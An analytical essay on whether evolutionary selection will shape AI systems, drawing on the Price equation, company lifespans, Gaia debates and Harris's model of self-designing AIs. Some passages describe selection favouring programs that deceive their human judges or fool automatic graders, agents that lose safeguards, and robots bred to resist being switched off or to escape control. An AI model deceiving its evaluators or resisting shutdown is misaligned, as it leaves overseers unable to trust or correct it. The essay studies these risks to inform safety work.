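The last column uses the previous section's rule to give the size of advantage below which chance largely decides what spreads. The rule assumes that all the competitors are competing for the same places and that each succeeds or fails independently. Under those assumptions, selection is about 9,000 times as sensitive to an advantage among published models as among states. But published models don't all compete for the same places. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data, for example, detects explicit images, so it hardly competes with a chatbot or a translation program.

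### A million copies of one model

Suppose a company runs a million copies of one model, all with the same instructions and the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves). Some copies will run longer or do more work than others, but the covariance term in the Price equation is zero, because a trait that does not vary cannot covary with success. Two copies may still answer the same question differently, since developers usually build some randomness into the answers. But new copies inherit the weights, not the answers, so even a difference that helps one copy is not passed on.

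Now suppose the million agents run on five models, with shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The effective number of variants, a common measure of variety, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Here it is about 3.5, and it would be the same for a billion agents split the same way.

The large number of copies could still matter in another way, by averaging out luck. If each copy succeeded or failed independently, a slightly better model with half a million copies would almost never lose to a slightly worse one by chance. But copies of one model can fail together, as in Lo and Zhao's model, for example because of a security flaw, a lawsuit or a decision to retire the model. If ρ is the correlation between the fortunes of any two copies, n copies average out luck only as well as

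n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent competitors. With a correlation of 0.2, a million copies are worth five independent competitors. Even with a correlation of 0.01, they are worth only 100. This isn't quite the geneticists' effective population size, but it has the same practical meaning here. A huge population of agents could be as exposed to chance as a handful of states.

Fine-tuning, memory or separate goals could make the copies into separate competitors. Fine-tuning is further training on extra examples, and it changes the model's weights, so anyone who copies the fine-tuned model copies the change too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads from Hugging Face, models with continued general training for 16%, and quantized models, which are compressed to run on cheaper machines, for 4%. Fine-tuning and continued training can add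 a lot of variation, while compression mostly adds slightly degraded copies.

Memory adds heritable variation only if agents pass it on. If a company wipes an agent's notes after every job, its agents will differ while they work, but later agents won't inherit those differences. If the company starts new agents from the notes of its most successful ones, the notes can evolve while the model stays the same. Separate goals also add heritable variation only if they are passed on. A million copies of a model that trade for different customers are rivals, and when customers copy a successful set of instructions, their own agents inherit it.

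The right count therefore depends on the trait. If training instils a tendency to deceive and nothing later changes it, the relevant population is the separately trained models, of which there may be about ten. If the tendency is a tactic recorded in agents' notes, the population could be in the millions. Hendrycks's forecast of strong selection among numerous AI agents is more plausible for such tactics than for dispositions that every copy of a model shares.

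### Selection within groups and between them

When agents belong to companies, and companies also compete, selection acts at two levels. The Price equation can separate them. If copying is exact, so that the inheritance term is zero, then

Δz̄ = Cov(Z, W) + E[Cov(z, w)]

Z and W are a group's average trait and average relative fitness, so the first term measures selection between groups. The second term is the covariance inside each group, averaged over all groups and weighted by their size, so it measures selection within groups.

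Suppose companies A and B each run 100 agents. Cooperative agents share what they learn with the rest of their company, and selfish ones don't. A selfish agent leaves one copy of itself, plus a bonus equal to the fraction of agents in its company that are cooperative. A cooperative agent gets the same bonus but leaves 0.2 fewer copies because it spends time helping.

| | Company A | Company B | Total |
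|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agents at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Copies left by cooperative agents | 80 × 1.6 = 128 | 20 × 1.0 = 20 | 148 |
| Copies left by selfish agents | 20 × 1.8 = 36 | 80 × 1.2 = 96 | 132 |
| Cooperative share afterwards | 78% | 17% | 53% |

Cooperation declines within both companies but increases overall, because the more cooperative company grows faster. In the equation, selection between companies contributes +0.051 and selection within them contributes −0.023, for a total of +0.029 after rounding.

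The result depends on how different the companies are. If they start with 55 and 45 cooperative agents instead of 80 and 20, the first term shrinks to +0.001, the second becomes −0.035, and the cooperative share falls to 47%. In this kind of model, cooperation spreads only if the fraction of total variation that lies between groups exceeds c/b, the individual sacrifice divided by the benefit to the group. Here c/b is 0.2, and the fraction is 0.36 for the 80/20 start and 0.01 for the 55/45 start.

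Even the gain in the first case is temporary. If the companies keep growing in the same way, the cooperative share peaks at about 60% after five rounds and falls below half by the eleventh, because company A makes up nearly the whole population by then and selfish agents are spreading inside it. Cooperation can last only if something keeps producing groups that differ, such as a process that starts new companies with agents from only the most cooperative old ones.

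### Why selection among large units is usually weak

Williams warned that competition within groups usually outweighs competition between them, and he, Fisher and Lewontin all gave versions of the argument for this. A population contains far fewer groups than individuals, so chance has more influence on selection between groups. Groups also last much longer than individuals, so much selection happens within each group before another replaces it.

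Suppose a cooperative trait lowers individual fitness by 1% per 25-year generation, and groups replace one another every 500 years. Over those 20 generations, selection within groups cuts the ratio of individuals with the trait to those without it by about 18%. A single round of selection between groups would have to raise that ratio by 22% to offset the loss. If groups lasted only 50 years, an increase of about 2% would be enough.

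Migration further weakens selection between groups by mixing them. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* says genetic selection between groups is thought to be almost absent in other species and rare among humans. It adds that human culture differs between groups much more than human genes do, which leaves more room for selection among cultures.

In 1995 the anthropologists Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast such selection could work. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports their finding that 18% of Mae Enga clans died out in each 25-year generation. Across the peoples they studied, it says, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, however, gives their estimate as 10%. Soltis and colleagues concluded that a custom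 that benefited groups could spread to most groups in a region in 500 to 1,000 years.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose clans with the custom never die out, clans without it die out at the median rate, and the surviving clans split to replace them. The custom would then take about 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from 10% to 90% of clans. At the lowest extinction rate in the sample, it would take about 6,800 years. These are minimum times, since real clans also die out for reasons unrelated to their customs.

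Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that when a clan died out after a defeat, most of its members survived and fled to other groups, which took them in. The refugees carry the losing clan's genes into the winning ones, which prevents much selection on genes. Selection can still act on customs, because newcomers tend to conform to the group they join and risk punishment if they don't. Richerson and colleagues also describe a case from southern Sudan in which the custom is known. The Nuer's rules about marriage payments helped them maintain larger tribes than the neighbouring Dinka and so field larger forces. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and often absorbed the people they defeated.

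Clans are small, however, and turnover falls steeply as groups get larger. Turchin points out that a New Guinea clan belongs to a tribe, the tribe to a dialect group, and the dialect group to a people with its own language. Clans disappeared often, tribes less often, and language groups very rarely, which is one reason the island still has more than a thousand languages. The anthropologist Meggitt, whom Turchin cites, estimated that 35% of Mae Enga men died from causes related to war, yet the fighting produced little selection among the larger groups. Turchin attributes this to mountains and forest that kept wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, one people after another spread across thousands of kilometres.

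Fierce competition among global systems therefore does not by itself show that selection among them is strong. The speed of selection depends on how often one unit replaces another, and a deadly rivalry can last for years without either side replacing the other. Useful norms can also spread when groups imitate successful neighbours, without any group dying out. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* presents a model in which this happens quickly, so the New Guinea estimate applies only to selection by extinction.

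### How long companies last

Companies disappear much faster than clans. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. It counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. Half of the companies disappeared within about ten years, whatever their line of business. Estimates of this half-life ranged from seven to twelve years, and the lowest came from a method that left out companies still alive at the end of the period. At a half-life of ten years, 82% of companies disappear in 25 years, compared with about 17% of New Guinea clans.

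Most of these deaths were not failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45%, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. The rest included departures from the stock market and a large category of other causes. A company that sells itself at a high price may have been very successful, and its products and staff often carry on inside the buyer, just as most members of a defeated clan can live on elsewhere. Treating every disappearance as a defeat would therefore greatly exaggerate the strength of selection.

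Daepp and colleagues' main result is that a company's risk of disappearing hardly depended on its age. This is a little surprising if selection sorts good companies from bad ones. If half of all new companies had a 15% yearly risk and the other half a 5% risk, the average would fall from 10% to about 6% among the survivors after 20 years, because the risky ones would disappear sooner. A constant risk suggests either that companies differ little in lasting quality or that something else, such as rigid habits or changing markets, weakens old companies as fast as selection removes bad ones.

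The pattern has exceptions. Fewer companies disappeared in their first few years on the market than a constant risk would predict, and companies that started out larger lasted longer. A constant risk of 10% a year would leave practically no companies after 200 years, yet some have lasted for centuries. The Japanese company Kongo Gumi dated from 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. Companies must therefore differ in some lasting ways, but the publicly traded companies that survive are not reliably the ones with the best prospects.

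### Yudkowsky's objection about copying

Fast turnover produces cumulative selection only if new companies resemble the successful old ones. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that the resemblance is too weak. He was answering a claim that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure, and he asked how much pressure they would produce.

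Companies compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies. But much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be copied into a new company. If a company has little in common with its great-great-grandparent, selection more than about four generations ago has left no trace. DNA is copied with only about one error per hundred million letters, so a gene with a 3% advantage can survive the 768 generations that Yudkowsky says it needs to spread, and later genes can build on it. Even if companies copied themselves perfectly, they would have had only about ten generations so far.

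Suppose each round of selection improves the surviving companies by an amount S, and each new company keeps a fraction h of whatever made its parent better than a typical new company. The total improvement cannot exceed S·h/(1 − h), however long selection continues. This limit equals one round's worth of improvement if h is 0.5, four rounds' worth if h is 0.8, and 99 rounds' worth if h is 0.99.

Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, but he regards this as mere sorting, like the absence of short-lived stars from the night sky. He thinks people design the complicated features of companies, and that bankruptcy adds only a little information about which designs worked.

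Nanodevices, hypothetical molecule-sized machines that build copies of themselves, have the opposite problem. They could copy with digital precision, and engineers could encrypt the instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them, so every working device would be identical. Even if a fault in assembly passed from one device to the next, it might shorten a copying time of 1,000 seconds by only a hundred-thousandth of a second, leaving selection almost nothing to act on. The devices would also run out of material after relatively few generations. Unless many of them kept dying and making room, reproduction would stop, and so would evolution. AI models are like nanodevices in that they are easy to copy exactly, and a company can check a file for changes before running it.

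A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied that selection can have dramatic results without building anything complex. If engineers made nanodevices that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them, one device whose descendants lack a working circuit would be enough to start unlimited growth. That takes a single mutation and a single step of selection, without the long accumulation that Yudkowsky describes.

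This reply is correct. Restraint is easier to lose than to build, so poor inheritance is a serious obstacle to companies or states evolving well-designed restraint, but a much smaller obstacle to the spread of an agent that has lost a safeguard. Encryption and checking help by making the first such mutation rare. They don't help once a working mutant has appeared, because it would copy itself as precisely as the original.

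Richerson and colleagues reply instead that models of cultural evolution work even when people copy one another inaccurately. One reason is conformity. If each of five teachers has an 80% chance of getting a custom right, a pupil who follows the majority gets it right 94% of the time. A group can therefore preserve a custom more faithfully than any of its members.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny is more sceptical about learning from many people. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* summarises his view that it dilutes each individual's influence and leaves a cultural trait without a clear parent, so selection on individual traits has little to act on. Both points can be true, since following the majority protects an established custom but makes it hard for one person's improvement to spread. This would favour selection between companies with different cultures over selection between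 the habits of individual employees.

### Family trees of AI models

Laufer and colleagues traced inheritance in a real population of AI models, those hosted on Hugging Face. Developers who upload a model there can record which earlier model they started from, and Laufer and colleagues used these records to build family trees. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 descendants over five generations. IBM's model had 18 children, 13 of them compressed versions and five fine-tuned ones. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. Most trees are broad and shallow like this, but some reach nearly 40 generations.

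The researchers then compared the models' metadata, short descriptions that list features such as a model's licence, languages and task. They treated them as a rough equivalent of DNA and measured how many distinctive terms two models shared. They used only fine-tuned models, leaving out compressed versions because these rarely have descendants, and merged models because these have more than one parent. Members of the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, so some inheritance clearly takes place.

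But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, the reverse of what random mutation would produce. If each child kept 90% of its parent's traits and changed the rest at random, two siblings would share only about 81%. Siblings can be more alike than that only if they tend to change in the same direction. In the extreme case, every child changes the same 10% in the same way, so the siblings are identical but still differ from their parent.

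Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases of inheritance, and the researchers could arrange the 20 most common licences in an order that accounted for 84% of the changes between them. The task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes fitted a single order. Models moved from supporting many languages towards English alone, and the documents describing them shrank to about half the length of those for their parent models.

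The licence changes are especially relevant to human control because a rule that a developer attaches to a model can disappear within one generation if nobody enforces it. Developers often replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one, even where the original terms may have forbidden it. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same agreement, but developers most often replaced it with one of two licences that have no such condition. Behaviour trained into the weights might be harder to lose than a licence, which is only a label.

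Laufer and colleagues interpret these trends as responses to pressures from the market and from developers' habits. That is plausible, but responding to such pressures isn't the same as natural selection. They measured how children differ from their parents, which belongs in the inheritance term of the Price equation, rather than whether models with certain traits had more children. Models do differ in how many children they have, but the trends in licences and languages could occur even if every model had the same number. Much of the change in this population seems to come from what people do to each new model rather than from which models they choose to copy.

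The data have some weaknesses. Developers do not record every link, and metadata reveal little about how a model behaves. Some of the resemblance between siblings could come from software that fills in the same description for every model it helps to make. About 30% of derived models have documents labelled as automatically generated.

The trees also make ancestry look simpler than it is. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers share improvements across lineages, because the lineages mix. Laufer and colleagues found that merged models were much rarer than other kinds of descendant. But when a developer takes a training method or a set of examples from a rival's model, there may be no recorded link between the two, so a model can inherit a great deal from outside its recorded family.

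## How a few large systems can adapt without many competitors

Kaczynski thinks that selection among a few dozen global systems would be too inefficient to make them fit for long-term survival. The mathematics of small populations partly supports this, since whether an advantage below about 2% spreads among 50 competitors depends largely on chance. But a system could also improve by keeping whatever helped it through past shocks, by learning from experience, or through deliberate design, and none of these obviously requires many rivals.

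### The dispute over Gaia

The biosphere is the extreme case because it has no rivals. In 1974 James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things keep the Earth habitable by regulating its environment. Most evolutionary biologists rejected it. In a 1981 review of Lovelock's first book on the subject, the molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle pointed out that natural selection could have produced such regulation only if organisms that contributed to it left more offspring than organisms that did not. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* reprints the passage.

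*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) summarises Richard Dawkins's better-known 1982 objection that the planet as a whole can't evolve by natural selection, because there is only one Earth and it has no daughter planets. The comparison between the world and a mammal's body fails for the same reason.

Doolittle, who has since become one of Gaia's defenders, suggests in *Darwinizing Gaia* (2025) that Lewontin's conditions should cover differences in how long things last as well as in how much they reproduce. Everything alive today descends from one ancestor, which was already a sophisticated cell and so must have had rivals. Their descendants died out. Doolittle thinks the surviving group probably lasted because of features of the group as a whole, such as its ecological diversity and its members' ability to acquire genes from one another. Such a group persists or goes extinct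 without ever reproducing.

He gives an example of a feature that can help a group last even though it harms individuals in the group. Suppose bacteria live in a tank at a constant temperature, and a mutation makes some of a cell's descendants grow best at other temperatures. Those descendants do badly, so selection among cells works against the mutation. But if the temperature starts to fluctuate, the varied family may outlast the uniform ones.

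Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that selection can act through survival alone, without reproduction or direct competition, and that a feature can arise for one reason and persist for another. For example, individual animals might travel far from their birthplace to avoid inbreeding, and so give their species a wide range that protects it from extinction. But they argue that selection by survival still needs a population. Any rivals of the present family of life disappeared long before most of the features that Gaia's supporters want to explain had appeared, so selection among those families can't account for these features.

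Another proposal, sequential selection, does not require competitors. Timothy Lenton and colleagues suggested in 2018 that when life damages its environment badly enough, it nearly dies out, and the system then settles into a new state. That state lasts if it is stable and soon ends in another crash if it is not. *Selection Principles for Gaia* (2019) describes this as selection by survival in which the trials happen one after another rather than at the same time. Hermida and Okasha reply that the process only finds states good enough to last for a while. Nothing makes the next state better than the previous one, as Lenton and colleagues concede.

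Hermida and Okasha also deny that sequential selection is Darwinian, using an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A school class might be unusually good at music because every child had intensive training, or because the school admitted only children who passed a music exam. Darwinian explanations are like the one about the exam, because they explain why a population contains some individuals and not others. Sequential selection is more like the training, because it involves a single planet changing over time.

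Arthur and Wilkinson, who support Gaia, argue in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (2026) that persistence can succeed or fail as an explanation whether or not biologists call it Darwinian. The label doesn't matter for Kaczynski's argument either, because a superpower that became safer through something like training would be just as safe as one that had survived selection.

### Whether persistence can build anything new

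*Does Gaia Play Dice?* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2023) uses dice games to distinguish real improvement from apparent improvement. In each game, the number on a die is the number of steps before it rolls again or leaves the game, so a high number represents a stable state.

In the first game, a large number of ten-sided dice roll once each. The average number among the dice still in play rises from 5.5 to 10 as dice with low numbers leave, although no die has changed. In the second, a single die rolls again and again, as in sequential selection. An observer who looks at a random moment sees 7 on average, because high numbers stay visible longer, but later rolls are no higher on average than earlier ones. Both results come from the timing of the observation.

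The third game adds memory. The die starts with one face and gains another each time it shows its highest number, much as a biosphere might keep some of the species that evolved before a crash. The average number at step t is then about

(2·∛(6t) + 1) / 3

which is 12 after a thousand steps and 121 after a million. So a single system can improve without any rivals, although here it takes a thousand times as long to become ten times as stable.

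Arthur and Nicholson leave total extinction out of these games for simplicity, but it would matter a lot for a system with no rivals to replace it. If rolling a 1 ended the second game, only 12% of dice would survive 20 rolls. Kaczynski's other argument is that a fatal failure could cut trial and error short, in which case memory would not help.

Arthur generalises the idea into what he calls cumulative selection, which has three conditions that a single system can meet. The system's features must vary, some of its states must last longer than others, and each state must last about as long as the ones shortly before it. A change that makes the system less stable soon gives way to another change, while one that makes it more stable tends to stay. Lewontin's conditions are a special case in which reproduction provides the continuity between successive states.

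His main example is a single combination lock that never reproduces. It has 23 wheels of 26 letters each and opens on one particular phrase. Someone who tried one random combination a second would need about 10²⁵ years to open it. If each wheel stuck when it reached the right letter, the lock would open in about a minute and a half. Even if the wheels could only stick in order from left to right, it would take less than ten minutes.

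Large numbers are a poor substitute for this kind of memory. Arthur calculates that a billion people making a billion random guesses each could expect to find a phrase of only about 12 letters. Each further letter multiplies the number of guesses needed by 26, so even a million times as many people would add only about four letters.

The lock example depends on wrong guesses being harmless. If each try had a one in 100 chance of destroying the lock, it would survive the slower search only 0.3% of the time, compared with 94% if the risk were one in 10,000. The example also depends on each correct letter staying in place as soon as it appears. A state's precautions against a rare disaster don't meet this condition, because until something tests them, a government has no more reason to keep a good precaution than a useless one. Persistence should therefore build up defences against frequent,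 survivable shocks, such as bad harvests or minor bank failures, much better than defences against a war that happens once.

Persistence can also produce new structures if lasting things combine. *From episodes to populations* (Adler, 2026) describes a system that constantly receives fresh supplies of two components, A and B. The compound AB lasts ten generations, ABAB lasts 50, and all other compounds fall apart immediately. Because AB lasts, it becomes common, so AB compounds meet more often and form ABAB. No compound copies itself, yet the population moves towards larger and more durable structures. But this works only because many components keep meeting at random. A few dozen states would meet too rarely, although the offices, companies and laws inside one state might be numerous enough.

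In October 2026, François Papale and colleagues used simulations to test a different way for traits to last without reproduction. Their paper, *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, models two types of unit, A and B, which form in a small environment and don't copy themselves. A unit can leave a lasting mark on the environment that makes its type more likely to form there. At regular intervals, an extinction removes every unit but leaves the marks. Type B initially forms twice as fast as type A, but type A leaves stronger marks.

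Type A won in all of these first runs. When only A left marks and resources were unlimited, it made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. When B also left marks, but half as effectively, and the two types competed for limited resources, A needed more than a dozen extinctions to reach a similar share. In later runs where B's units left marks half as strong as A's but lasted twice as long, the two types ended up about equally common.

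In the largest simulation, Papale and colleagues linked 100 environments in a grid, and only one produced A at first. At each extinction, every unit had a 1% chance of moving to a neighbouring environment instead of disappearing. B's units again lasted twice as long, but they left no marks. A dominated the grid after 20 extinctions and had almost completely replaced B after 35.

These results show that a trait can spread through its effects on the environment even if everything that carries it repeatedly dies. Something similar could happen when a company fails but leaves behind trained staff and technical standards that shape the next one. Papale and colleagues suggest that corporations and social institutions might evolve in this way, but they have not tested it. Their model also does not show that evolution can work without a large population. They list a population large enough to avoid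 drift among the requirements for evolution, with or without reproduction, but don't say how large it must be. The simulations included no new mutations, so they only sorted two types that existed from the start.

### Learning and imitation

A system that learns can test changes internally and keep the useful ones. Arthur's example is the training of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models. A network starts out making bad predictions. At each step, the training program measures the error on a sample of data and works out which small change to the weights would reduce it fastest:

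new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

Training changes a network's weights a lot while its predictions are bad and less as they improve, so good weights last longer than bad ones. Arthur admits that this variation is not random, because the gradient directs it. That makes the process less like natural selection but much more efficient. A company can adapt a single network this way over a very large number of steps without any rival network.

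A system that learns can largely make up for having few competitors by running many trials. If one version of a program completes 51% of its tasks and another completes 50%, a company that tries each version on 100 tasks will pick the better one only about 56% of the time. With 10,000 tasks each, it will do so 92% of the time. A company with two versions can therefore detect a difference so small that, among 50 competing companies, luck would mostly determine whether the better version spread. But the company needs a test that it can easily repeat many times and that measures the right thing.

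Organisations have fewer opportunities to do this. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that companies that can't foresee which policy will be profitable often copy profitable rivals, or try something new and keep it if profits rise. Imperfect copying can produce useful novelties by accident. But Alchian doubted that trial and error would reliably lead a company to the best policy. If the market changes at the same time as the policy, the company can't tell which affected its profits, and moving towards a better policy may first cause losses that ruin the company.

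Learning is hardest where a mistake would be fatal. Hermida and Okasha make a related point about Gaia by imagining a coin biased towards heads. If it lands heads once, nobody can tell whether the bias or luck was responsible. Similarly, one planet's survival is little evidence of why it survived. A great power has the same problem when it judges its nuclear policy by its own record. A policy with a 1% annual risk of disaster would have a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one, and a policy with a tenth of that risk would have a 92% chance. Eighty years without a disaster would therefore only about double the odds that the policy was the safer one rather than the riskier one.

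People can avoid some of this difficulty by reasoning, because they can work out that something is dangerous before it destroys them. Governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals without needing a series of earlier catastrophes to learn from. Kaczynski doubts that anyone can predict how complex societies will develop, but governments could act on a forecast about the atmosphere without predicting how society would develop.

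Kaczynski's more serious reply would be Proposition 2, that competition puts those who act with foresight at a disadvantage. Learning doesn't change that. A ruler in his forest kingdoms example could know that the trees were running out and still have to cut them down to pay for an army.

The reply applies only to precautions that pay off late, and even then the result depends on how large a disadvantage they are. Suppose states without a precaution choose to adopt it ten times as often as states with it choose to drop it, and that such decisions are rare. In the Moran process with 50 competitors, a precaution that lowers fitness by 1% would be in use everywhere about 86% of the time. If it lowered fitness by 10%, the figure would fall to about 5%. Among a million competitors, even the 1% precaution would almost never last.

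Having few competitors can help foresight because it leaves more room for judgement, good or bad. Large sacrifices would still require either an agreement that also bound rivals or a way to get the same result with less sacrifice.

### AI systems that design their successors

Design can change a system much faster than trial and error. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, published in April 2026, Kenneth Harris of University College London models AI systems that design their successors. In the standard model of biological evolution, mutations are random and reversible, so a population can return to an earlier type. But an AI system might design a successor very different from itself. Harris therefore represents the possible programs as a tree with endless branches. Each program is a point, its possible successors branch off from it, and evolution never returns to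 an earlier point.

Two sets of numbers determine what happens. The design probability Q_nm is the chance that program m, if it produces a successor at all, produces program n. It depends on how program m works, and people don't control it. The fitness f_m is the amount of computing power that people give to m's successors. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm · f_m · y_m(t)

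Each program's share is its amount divided by the total. In this model, people decide which programs multiply, choosing among options that the programs determine.

A program's long-run success depends on its descendants more than on its own fitness. Harris measures it with the lineage exponent. If Z_n(s) is the total size of program n's line of descent after s generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

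g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s goes to infinity

A program's exponent is the long-run average factor by which its line of descendants grows in each generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Their exponents are then 1 and 2. A's line is three times as large as B's after one generation, but after ten generations A's line still has 3 members and B's has 512. Selection in this model favours programs that design successful successors, even if the programs themselves have low fitness.

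Harris shows that fitness need not rise in such a process. On a tree with a single branch, each program might design one successor slightly worse than itself. People would have nothing better to select, so fitness could fall to zero. If every program has some fixed chance of designing a successor at least as good as itself, the population's long-run growth has a lower bound, but average fitness can still rise and fall forever.

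Harris proves that average fitness converges on the highest value that any line of descent can reach or approach, provided that fitness has an upper limit and a stronger condition, called η-locking, holds. Under η-locking, every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only produces copies of the same kind.

Locking works because it stops good designs from getting lost, as the sticking wheels do in Arthur's example. Suppose that η is 10% and the highest fitness is 2. Locked copies of a program with that fitness double in every generation. Unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their successors to locked lines, so as a group they grow by a factor of at most 1.8. After 50 generations, the ratio of locked copies to unlocked programs has grown by a factor of at least about 194. Nearly the whole population therefore eventually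 consists of programs that design nothing new. If fitness has no upper limit, the guarantee fails, because a new program can outgrow every earlier locked line even though most of its own successors are useless.

High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who judge it:

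f = f_C + f_D

He assumes that a program can have any combination of capability and deception, and that each passes to successors independently of the other. With locking and an upper limit, total fitness can reach its maximum only if both parts do, so selection favours programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible. For example, if capability contributes 5 to fitness and deception adds 1, a capable deceiver grows 1.2 times as fast per generation as an equally capable honest program. Over 25 generations, it grows about 95 times as much, so capability alone does not protect the honest program.

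The same reasoning shows how people could avoid this result. If checks caught deceivers often enough to lower their fitness, f_D would be highest for honest programs, and selection would favour honesty. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. He expects programs to exploit flaws in those tests too, but the tests would not specifically favour deceiving people. This may help less than it seems, since an agent that learns to fool an automatic grader, like those in the OpenAI evaluation, may also mislead the people who rely on the grades.

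Even a well-chosen measure of fitness does not rule out disasters. Harris proves that if a program's expected benefit to people is bounded and depends smoothly on its fitness, the average benefit will settle at the value for the fittest programs. But a decline in the share of bad programs would not help much if a single one could cause a catastrophe.

Harris's model leaves out drift, the effect of chance on which programs spread or die out. It treats the population as a set of shares that can be divided without limit, so a program with a billionth of the computing power still grows exactly as its fitness predicts. The model therefore can't settle whether selection works among a few AI systems. In a small population, the best program could disappear by chance before it left a locked copy. If each successor has a 10% chance of being locked (η = 10%) and the program designs only five, there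 is a 59% chance that none of them is locked, whereas in Harris's equations a tenth always are. The model also leaves out communication between programs, borrowing of code from other lines, and changes of strategy in response to people or rivals.

A developer could prevent this kind of loss without a larger population by saving every version and returning to the best one when a new design fails. With enough tests, a company with three models could then improve them about as reliably as one with thousands, though perhaps more slowly, because it would try fewer designs. This method would work equally well for any trait the tests rewarded, including deception. So for AI models, small numbers are a weak reason to expect poor adaptation, as long as someone keeps the old versions and can still choose which one to run. States are in a worse position because, although a government can repeal a failed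 reform, it can't test a policy for avoiding nuclear war 10,000 times or restore the country to its earlier state if the policy fails.

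## Whether people still decide which AI systems are copied

A developer who keeps old versions of a model and chooses which one to run is much like a dog breeder. Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this comparison. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped human control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from competition in the wild among varied copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

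### Two meanings of "natural selection"

Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies inherit some of the variation, and people often kill dogs that attack humans or stop them from breeding. Many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result, which is close to the opposite of selfish. So selfish systems will not necessarily win just because Lewontin's conditions hold.

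Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks reaches this conclusion by using "natural selection" in two senses. In simplified form, the argument they object to is:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, so it is natural selection.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish individuals.
3. AI development will therefore tend to produce selfish systems.

If "natural selection" includes breeding, the first step is true, but docile dogs are a counterexample to the second. The evidence for the second step comes from wild organisms, whose reproduction nobody plans. Boudry and Friederich call this blind selection.

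In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference does not affect whether a population evolves, but they argue that it is crucial to which traits evolve, and Hendrycks's forecast is about traits.

They are right that the forecast does not follow from biology. But Hendrycks also argues that competition leaves companies and armies little choice about what to select, and this argument does not depend on what "natural selection" means. If the most profitable agents break the law without getting caught, a company might deliberately breed them. So the dispute is partly about what the people who choose AI systems will reward.

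### Domesticated does not mean safe

Boudry and Friederich say that domesticated systems can be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Those AI systems would be fully domesticated, since people would control every step of their reproduction.

People can also breed harmful traits without meaning to. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders aim at a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals and gradually change the breed. Someone who keeps using the most flattering chatbot is selecting unconsciously. In their original paper on evolvable AI, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis plants for more of the drug THC. Boudry replies that talk of plants or programs manipulating us adds nothing, because the purposes are still human.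 He compares such AI systems to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. That seems right about who is responsible, but the comparison also shows that human control over reproduction does not protect the people who use the product.

Boudry and Friederich also accept that feral AI would be a grave danger. They quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a huge area where millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the factory makes more of the winners. Boudry and Friederich would expect such robots to seek dominance and resist being switched off after many generations. They do not rule out that somebody will set up such a contest on purpose, or that AI systems will escape by accident.

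Sufficiently intelligent AI systems that escaped human control could plan their own successors, so they would not necessarily undergo blind selection. Boudry and Friederich think this would make the systems' evolution less Darwinian than anything in nature. People would be no safer, however, because they would still have lost control over copying. If many such systems competed, selection among them would also continue, because those whose plans produced successful successors would spread.

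### Competition in aviation and nuclear power

Hendrycks argues that competition will erode safety. Boudry and Friederich respond with two industries in which competition improved it. One is aviation, where airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, so they investigate accidents thoroughly and advertise their safety records. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Better engineering and government regulation also made flying safer.

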